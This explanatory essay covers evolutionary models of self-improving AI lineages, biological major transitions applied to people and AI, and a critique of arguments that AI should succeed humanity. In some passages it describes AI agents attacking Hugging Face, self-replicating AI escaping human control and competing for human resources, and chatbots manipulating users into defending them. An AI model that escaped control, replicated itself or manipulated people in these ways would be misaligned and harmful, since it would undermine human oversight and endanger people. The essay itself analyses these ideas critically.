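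Let p be the share of wet years and f the share of wet-year seeds. The growth that a line loses per generation by having the wrong f, measured in natural logarithms, is

R(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Lo and Zhao call this growth regret, and it equals a standard measure in information theory of how much two probability distributions differ. If the climate changes so that the best f moves from 0.5 to 0.8, a line that stays at 0.5 has a regret of 0.193, which means it grows about 18% less per generation than it could.

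At the time of the change, a minority already has the new best behaviour and the majority has the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, neither group changes its behaviour, and the minority gradually outgrows the majority.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the majority also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring inherit the result.
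- In agent-directed evolution, the majority generates n variants of itself in each generation before it learns. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour, and that variant then learns as before.

Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, between zero and a maximum, ρ. Let λ be 0.3, ρ be 1 and n be 3. Learning alone takes the majority from 0.5 to 0.59 in one generation. If the three variants close 20%, 55% and 80% of the gap, they reach 0.56, 0.665 and 0.74. The evaluator picks the variant at 0.74, and learning takes it to 0.758.

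| How the population adapts | Formula for the long-run rate | Rate | Regret removed per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2R(0.5) | 0.39 | 32% |
| Selection and learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.71 | 51% |
| Selection, learning and search | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2(1 + ½ + ⅓) | 4.38 | 98.7% |

The factor of 2 appears because regret is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap. Selection doesn't appear in the last two formulas because, as the majority learns, the minority loses its advantage and stops spreading. In the long run, all improvement therefore comes from learning and search.

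The learning rule has the same form as guided variation, with λ in place of a, although Lo and Zhao compare it to economists' models of gradual adjustment. The target is in the equation from the start, like the bakers' best rising time.

#### When the better type starts rare

With selection alone, the population doesn't improve much until the minority becomes common. If the minority's starting share is q₀, the expected wait grows like ln(1/q₀)/R(0.5), so in this example each tenfold reduction in the starting share adds about 12 generations. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If no member of the population has the better behaviour, selection alone can't produce it. Learning and search avoid the seed penalty because they improve the majority without replacing it.

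In the 200,000 simulated histories, the best behaviour moved from 0.4 to 0.6, a value that one individual in 10,000 already had. With λ at 0.1, selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the regret. Learning cut this to 22, and adding a single variant per generation, with ρ at 0.5, cut it to 6.2.

Learning doesn't always give a higher long-run rate than selection alone. In the seed example, it does so only if λ is more than about 0.175. If λ is 0.1, the rate is 0.21 with learning and 0.39 without it. Weak learning improves the majority just enough to protect it from replacement, so the population adapts faster at first but takes longer to get very close to the best behaviour.

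#### How much to search

Extra variants always speed up adaptation, but each adds less than the one before. When ρ is 1, the tenth variant adds 0.2 to the rate and the hundredth adds 0.02. When ρ is 0.5, an unlimited number of variants can't add more than 1.39, and three variants give a total rate of 1.68 instead of 4.38. The most impressive figure in the table therefore depends on the assumption that one variant can, by chance, close almost the entire gap.

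The rate is also per generation, not per unit of time. If each variant takes as long to test as a round of learning, and the tests run one after another, a generation with three variants takes four times as long as one with learning alone. With ρ at 0.5, the rate per unit of time is then 0.42, lower than the 0.71 for learning alone.

Lo and Zhao let the agent choose the number of variants that makes adaptation cheapest. When λ is 0.1 and a variant costs 5% as much as a round of learning, the best number is nine if ρ is 1, five if ρ is 0.5 and three if ρ is 0.2. To save money, an agent should therefore search less on harder problems, because extra attempts help less.

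### Searching for the wrong target

The results so far assume that the evaluator knows the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The majority then approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one. With three variants and the values above, it closes almost 99% of the distance in about two generations. Adding variants speeds this up, while the majority's measured performance keeps improving.

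The minority eventually takes over because it still has the right behaviour, and selection in this model depends on real growth rather than the evaluator's opinion. The table below shows roughly how long this takes if the right target is 0.8 and the minority starts as one individual in 10,000.

| Evaluator's target | Growth the majority ends up losing per generation | Generations until the minority makes up half the population |
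|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 0.7 | 2.5% | 350 |
| 0.3 | 41% | 18 |

Selection corrects large errors quickly and small ones very slowly. A target of 0.3 leaves the majority worse off than if it had never adapted, since it lost only 18% under its old behaviour, but selection soon removes the error. A target of 0.7 improves on the old behaviour, so it lasts far longer. This is harmless if small errors remain small, but a program that redesigns itself hundreds of times might base many later changes on a slightly wrong target before it was replaced.

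Harris's exponents help to explain the difference. A majority with the right target eventually grows as fast as the minority, so both survive. If the majority has the wrong target, its long-run growth factor is lower than the minority's, and its share shrinks towards zero.

This rescue depends on a group that already behaves correctly and on selection that is independent of the evaluator. AI development often lacks both. A company may use the same test to guide improvements and to choose which versions to keep, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Selection then favours the same mistake that the search for improvements does. In Harris's model, too, people determine fitness by how they allocate computing, so if their judgement is wrong, selection does not correct it.

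### How well the assumptions fit real systems

The tree describes the Darwin Gödel Machine fairly well, because each new agent has one parent. But its agents lose fitness as they gain working children, whereas Harris gives each program a fixed fitness. Companies' AI models fit the tree less well, since developers combine code, data and methods from many earlier systems, including their competitors', and Harris says the tree rules out such merging.

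The model also leaves out communication between programs, alliances and any response to what other programs or people do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages, so programs can already influence one another in ways the model omits. Such influence could leave a program with no single fitness. Suppose a program borrows its rivals' best ideas and has a fitness of 2 while inventive rivals are common, but only 0.5 once it has driven them out. Nobody could calculate its lineage exponent without knowing which other programs were present. Economists and biologists use game theory for such cases, and Harris proposes it as a next step.

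*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a companion model of people's responses. In it, AI systems affect how fast the human population grows, and people's reactions affect how fast the systems reproduce. Selection can favour systems that help people, even when helping reduces the systems' immediate reproduction, but only if people direct their support accurately and the systems continue to depend on it.

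If helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, and people give 20% more copies to systems they judge helpful, helpful systems spread only if people classify more than about 75% of systems correctly. If the number of systems doubles while people's total support stays the same, the bonus falls to 10%, and helpful systems only about break even when people classify every system correctly. Lo and Zhao find that growing AI populations can dilute human support in this way. They also find that selection may favour too little helpful behaviour for people to survive.

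The model of search leaves out mutation, so it understates what selection alone can do. Under selection alone, a behaviour that nobody has at the start never appears in the model. If one offspring in a million acquired the best behaviour by chance, selection would spread it to half the population in roughly 65 generations.

In the model, every variant also moves towards the target, and the evaluator always recognises the best one. Real attempts are much less reliable. AIDE² accepted only seven of 99 rewrites. If only 7% of variants helped and the agent discarded the rest, three variants per generation would raise the long-run rate from 0.71 to about 1.12, rather than to 4.38. Learning would then contribute more than search, although the model gives no reason to expect learning to be reliable either.

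Finally, the term "agent-directed" overstates how much the agent controls in these equations. The agent chooses how many variants to generate, but its learning rate, reach and target never change. In a system like the one *Hyperagents* (2026) describes, where agents can edit the procedure that modifies them, λ and ρ could change between generations.

Even a simple change of this kind makes a big difference. If λ stays at 0.3, about 17% of the original gap remains after five generations of learning. If the fraction of the gap that each generation leaves starts at 0.7 and halves every generation, less than 0.02% remains after five, and convergence keeps accelerating, so no fixed rate describes it. If easy improvements run out instead, λ may fall towards zero and the program may never reach its target. Lo and Zhao leave such feedback to future research.

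Neither paper fits its model to data from real lines of AI systems. Harris proves theorems and illustrates them with invented trees, and Lo and Zhao's numbers come from formulas and simulations. Some of the missing quantities are measurable. For example, researchers could use an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's to count how often a child does at least as well as its parent, and so estimate η for that system. They would have to retest many of the agents, because a noisy score can make a worse child look better than its parent. The estimate would apply only to the tasks tested and the language model the agents used.

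## Whether machine intelligence is a new stage of evolution, 1995 to 2026

The equations of Harris and of Lo and Zhao can't identify a new stage of evolution. Biologists have a separate theory of the largest changes in the history of life. This theory concerns what kinds of things reproduce and how they pass on information.

### Major transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and a short paper on the same subject, *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995). In the paper, they wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect living things to become more complex over time. Some nevertheless have. Animals are more complex than single-celled organisms such as amoebas, and amoebas are more complex than bacteria. They suggested that a series of unusual events, the major transitions,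 might explain the increase.

One of these events produced the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi. Two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, had each lived and divided independently, but after they began living together, their descendants lost the ability to reproduce without each other. The archaeon's descendants supplied the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium's became mitochondria, which provide its energy.

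Another event produced animals. Cells that used to separate after dividing stayed together, and in time they specialised. A skin cell still divides, but its line ends when the animal dies, because only eggs and sperm lead to the next generation.

In both cases, things that once replicated independently can now replicate only as parts of a larger unit. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) quotes this rule from the 1995 paper. The rule gives one criterion for a major transition, a new kind of reproducing individual. The other criterion is a new way of passing on information, and a change can meet one without the other. In an interview on Web of Stories, Maynard Smith gave sex as an example of a transition, because offspring receive information from two parents instead of one. But Szathmáry took sex off the list in *Toward major evolutionary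 transitions theory 2.0* (2015), partly because a couple's offspring are not new couples but single individuals who have to find their own partners.

| Change | New reproducing individual? | New way of passing on information? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | Yes: two microbes reproduce as one cell | Yes: the cell combines the genes of both partners |
| Animals | Yes: many cells reproduce as one body | Yes: cells also pass on which genes are switched on |
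| Sex | No | Yes: offspring combine genes from two parents |
| Human societies with language | Disputed | Yes: people pass on knowledge in words |

Critics complained that the 1995 list of major transitions lacked unity, and many biologists now count only changes that create a new population of reproducing individuals. Szathmáry also still counts changes in how information is stored and transmitted, and he considers the combination of the two criteria a strength of the theory.

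The choice matters for machines because computers may already meet the information criterion. Jablonka (2005), in *Evolution of information in major transitions*, points out that nervous systems led to a new type of heredity, in which animals pass on learned behaviour. Software adds to speech and print a kind of text that a machine can carry out, whereas a printed recipe needs a cook. But computers could meet the information criterion even if people always wrote and ran every program, so meeting it doesn't make machines successors to humans.

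### Why "stage" is misleading

Major evolutionary transitions don't replace earlier forms of life, so the word "stage" can mislead by suggesting that they do. One line of bacteria became mitochondria, but other bacteria went on living as before and have survived every transition since. Szathmáry accepts that one can still regard the Earth as a planet dominated by simple cells.

The average complexity of life can also rise without any upward tendency. Szathmáry suggests testing explanations against a model in which complexity changes at random but can't fall below the minimum for a living thing. Suppose every lineage starts at that minimum. At each step it is equally likely to gain or lose one unit of complexity, except that a lineage at the minimum stays there instead of losing one. After 100 steps, lineages are on average 7.5 units above the minimum, but the minimum is still the most common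 level. Someone who looked only at the average, or at the most complex lineage, might wrongly conclude that lineages tend to become more complex.

Futurists often describe a ladder of stages. Ray Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs. According to *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, they begin with physics and chemistry and end with the conquest of the universe. By contrast, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that the evolutionary transitions could easily not have happened and that there might never be another, as *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) recounts.

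A transition can also be minor. Szathmáry counts lichens, which combine a fungus with an alga, among the "limited" transitions because they did not give rise to a vast range of new forms. Even if people and machines formed a new kind of individual, it might be no more important to the rest of life than lichens are.

People who say that machines will succeed us may mean that machines will displace people, that people and machines will merge, or that something people made will become an inherited part of human life. These outcomes have different requirements.

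### Replacement

Butler and Moravec had imagined machines taking over from people, and the biologists in the PNAS exchange on evolvable AI described how this could happen through evolution. AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The system wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Szathmáry warned that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans" in a new major transition. The paper's abstract, on The Living Library, describes this transition as a possible "Life 2.0".

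This mechanism requires AI systems that reproduce with inherited variation, escape human control, and compete for things people need. The paper also suggests a way for such systems to adapt without waiting for lucky mutations. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model might predict which functions it needs to spread, then find suitable code and add it to itself, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. The paper accepts that AI is less likely to dominate or outcompete people if they keep control of its reproduction, as breeders do.

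AI systems still do not reproduce independently. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are not known to have left a self-sustaining line of descendants.

It is also unclear whether replacement would be a major transition. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares the replacement of one human society by another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain, which created no new kind of individual. Machines that reproduced would be new individuals, but replacement would not meet the 1995 rule, because the people displaced would not have become parts of the machines. It could still meet the information criterion, because machines could inherit improvements their predecessors had acquired or designed.

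#### Dependence on human industry

One objection to replacement is that a program can copy itself but not the computer it runs on. People still have to make, power and repair computers, and if they stopped, the machines would eventually stop too.

Many organisms, however, depend on others to reproduce. Butler gave the example of clover, which needs the bumblebee to reproduce. Another example is a cancer that spreads between dogs through living tumour cells. Its cells descend from those of a dog that died long ago, and they have been accumulating mutations and undergoing selection ever since, even though they can't make a dog. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the biologist Paul Rainey counts such cancers as populations that evolve in their own right.

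This reply refutes the claim that dependent machines can't reproduce or evolve, but it gives much less support to the claim that they will replace us. A tumour that killed every dog would die out with them, and so would a program that destroyed the industry it depended on.

Dependence nevertheless protects people less than one might expect. A virus uses machinery that a cell needs for its own purposes, and a feral program would similarly use computers that people keep running for banks and hospitals, so cutting off its supply could be very expensive. Machines could also depend on human industry while needing very few people. If supplying a data centre took a thousand kinds of work and machines could do all but ten, they would need perhaps only a few thousand technicians and have no use for anybody else.

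### Merger

In September 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg asked in PNAS whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. They thought the same dependence that hinders replacement could lead the two to merge.

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of Rainey and Hochberg's article. They imagine an AI system embedded in institutions worldwide, which advises people and learns from them. It does not replicate, though it probably modifies its own code in response to feedback. Economic competition favours systems that fit well into human networks, so people come to rely on them more. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs: AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they receive. If humans and AI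 merged into one evolutionary individual, people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

For this to be a transition, selection would have to act on people and AI together. An outside arrangement can provide a way for the pair to reproduce together, so they don't have to evolve one first. Rainey calls this arrangement a scaffold, and his 2023 article describes an experiment that demonstrates one.

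Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put red and green versions of the same bacterium into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture, which looks yellow, and used each to start two new ones. In a control, they chose the 30 survivors at random. After 35 rounds, every control community was green, because green cells grow faster, but the selected communities were still yellow. Selection among communities had overcome selection among cells, even though red and green bacteria cannot reproduce as a pair.

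Only the wells and the experimenters kept the partners together. Rainey expects that, with continued selection, the bacteria would evolve interactions that preserved the mixture without help, and he cites theoretical models in which this happens. Laws and customs could keep people and AI together as the wells did the bacteria.

Merged individuals would also have to reproduce. If everyone belonged to the same human–AI composite, there would be only one, so it would have no rivals and, like Bostrom's singleton, would not undergo selection. Several cultures might each have their own AI system, and Bownds suggests that competition between cultures could become competition between such hybrids. But competing societies don't necessarily reproduce. Rainey pointed out in 2023 that they don't leave offspring societies that resemble them the way beehives produce new beehives.

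In his 2026 article, Rainey largely accepts this difficulty. He describes today's language models as "persistence without descent", because retraining lets them keep improvements without reproducing. Such systems can affect which people have more children, but this alone does not make people and AI a unit that evolves. They would come closer if, for example, institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system, though even then the composite of human and AI would not itself reproduce.

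Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that people and AI could share some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to think as a single mind.

### Growth from within

The complex cell formed from two microbes that had lived separately, whereas people made AI. Rainey's 2026 article proposes the term "autogenic transition" for cases in which parents come to reliably pass on something their lineage has produced. The combination of lineage and product must then vary, reproduce and inherit its own traits.

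Most things that lineages produce never become part of a new individual. A duplicated gene remains part of the existing organism, while a beaver's dam or a human language affects later generations but stays separate from them. Transmissible cancers escape the organism and form their own lineages. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a group sometimes founded new groups, much as eggs and sperm give rise to new animals. This is Rainey's closest biological precedent, but those mutants were living cells that could already divide, unlike a manufactured object.

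#### A family's AI

Rainey proposed in 2023 that a rule giving every child a copy of a parent's AI, with whatever it has learned from that parent, would be enough for an autogenic transition to occur. AI would not have to enter human genes. He noted that families already do something similar when a child gets a parent's old phone with its apps and subscriptions. He expects inheritance from one parent to work best, since children normally inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, which prevents conflict between two sets of mitochondria.

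Suppose half of all mothers use assistant A and raise three children on average, and the other half use assistant B and raise two. If each child receives a copy of the mother's assistant, 60% of the next generation has A, and after five generations 88% does. Selection has acted on pairs of people and assistants, even though no assistant can reproduce without help. If children instead get whatever assistant the phone company is selling that year, the difference in family size has no effect on which assistants spread.

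Present-day AI is much closer to the second case. It also changes too fast for a family's version to last. If updates each year replace a fifth of what remains of an assistant's learning from the mother, about 0.4% of it is left by the time her daughter is 25. Companies send most updates to all their customers at once, so improvements spread between families instead of passing from parent to child.

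People and their assistants therefore don't share a reproductive fate. Helping its owner raise children doesn't help an assistant spread through sales, except when parents choose it for that reason. A law could change this by requiring inheritance, but Rainey worries that a government or religious group might use such a law to spread algorithms that served its own ends. Selection over the five generations in the example would also take more than a century.

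#### Businesses that leave descendants

Selection among businesses could work much faster. Yudkowsky had thought that new companies resemble their parents too loosely for selection among them to achieve much. Rainey suggests that AI could remove this limitation. If a portable AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar company. Market competition would then favour businesses that produced successful descendants. These businesses would probably hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* makes a preliminary case for a similar route.

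No such line of businesses is known. A restaurant chain copies its manual to every new branch, but as long as head office controls the branches, the chain is growing rather than reproducing. For the chain to reproduce, its branches would have to become independent and start branches of their own.

This route also leaves people partly outside the new individual, because they could still reproduce independently of it. The business might reproduce, but it would recruit its human parts instead of producing them, and whether its staff had children would not affect whether the business left descendants.

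Rainey warns that the lineage that begins a transition may not end up in charge. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes, and the nucleus now controls it. People could likewise become essential but subordinate, an outcome Blackmore also imagined in 2010. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the composite of people and AI would favour whatever arrangement worked best.

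### Whether succession would be good

We can use evolutionary theory to describe how each of these outcomes might happen, but not to decide whether we should want them. People who welcome the replacement of humanity by AI are sometimes called successionists. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit quotes several of them and rejects their conclusion.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, known for his work on how machines learn from rewards, compares AI to children. He says we guide and teach our children but don't treat them as machines to control, and in the end they become their own beings. Moravec called future machines "mind children" for a similar reason. The comparison gives some support to the view that it would be wrong to control a thinking, feeling machine for ever, but less to letting machines replace humans, because children don't normally bring other families to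 an end when they grow up. Kulveit adds that most people want their own children to inherit the future and haven't agreed to give it to anyone else's machines.

Others argue from fairness that if a machine can suffer or enjoy its life, the material it is made of shouldn't matter, any more than a person's race does. This argument depends on whether machines can have such experiences, which nobody knows. Even if they can, equal consideration would protect people as well as machines. Mistreating a conscious machine would be wrong, but equal consideration would not give it a right to replace us.

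Some also argue that succession is inevitable. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. If they are right, our choice affects only who builds the machines and when. That doesn't show that the result will be good or that we have a duty to hasten it, just as a doctor who can't save a patient has no duty to hasten the death. The history of major evolutionary transitions doesn't support inevitability either, if Maynard Smith and Szathmáry were right that those transitions might never have happened.

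Some successionists believe that physics gives the universe a direction. A statement of the principles of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress, argues that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into disorder, and that people should help this process along. But the fact that a process turns a lot of energy into disorder is not a reason to help it along, since a forest fire does the same.

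The same problem affects any argument from what evolution favours to what is good. Fitness measures how well something copies itself, and the transmissible cancer that kills Tasmanian devils has done so very successfully. Hochberg says that a merger of people and AI would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many past transitions took away the parts' autonomy yet led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That fairly describes cells and mitochondria, but it would reassure us about people only if complexity and stability mattered more than the autonomy they had lost. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg also want people to keep their agency and consider it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive.

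An evolutionary origin makes an outcome neither good nor bad. A better case for succession would begin with a claim about value, for example that a world of wiser and happier minds is better whether or not they are human. It would then have to show that the machines we are likely to get would have such minds. Selection doesn't guarantee this, and Bostrom feared that competition would eliminate play and art.

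Kulveit accuses successionists of switching between two claims. The modest one is that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable. The much stronger one is that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. He accepts that the modest claim may be true, since a wiser humanity might decide to hand over to machines after long reflection. But he thinks people today are in no position to make that decision for everyone who comes after them.

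### Why the belief spreads

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. Dawkins took a similar approach when he explained how priests could pass the idea of celibacy on to boys.

Kulveit starts with people who build AI. Many of them know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they work to make it more capable and want to think of themselves as good. Other people are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, frightened of extinction, or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. Centuries of useful inventions have also taught people to expect good things from technology. Psychologists call the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance, and Kulveit expects ideas that relieve it to spread.

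Successionism relieves it very effectively. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the engineer who builds AI is a hero, and being made obsolete by AI is like being succeeded by one's children. People can assemble the doctrine from older ideas about progress, cruelty to animals and the rights of outsiders. Chatbots may help to spread the doctrine too. Kulveit argues that chatbots that claim to be conscious, or form close bonds with users, can persuade people to defend them and pass on their messages, though companies have reasons to train their models to deny consciousness.

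This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, so one could test whether successionism is more common among them. If it is, they might hold the belief because they need comfort, but they might also know more about AI, or have chosen the work because they already held the belief. The same tension can also produce quite different beliefs. Kulveit mentions engineers who tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build AI first.

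None of this settles whether successionism is true. A comforting belief can be correct, and a similar account could explain the belief that humanity is irreplaceable, which is also comforting. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons separately, in an appendix. If he is right about why it spreads, its popularity is poor evidence for it, because it would have spread even if it were false.
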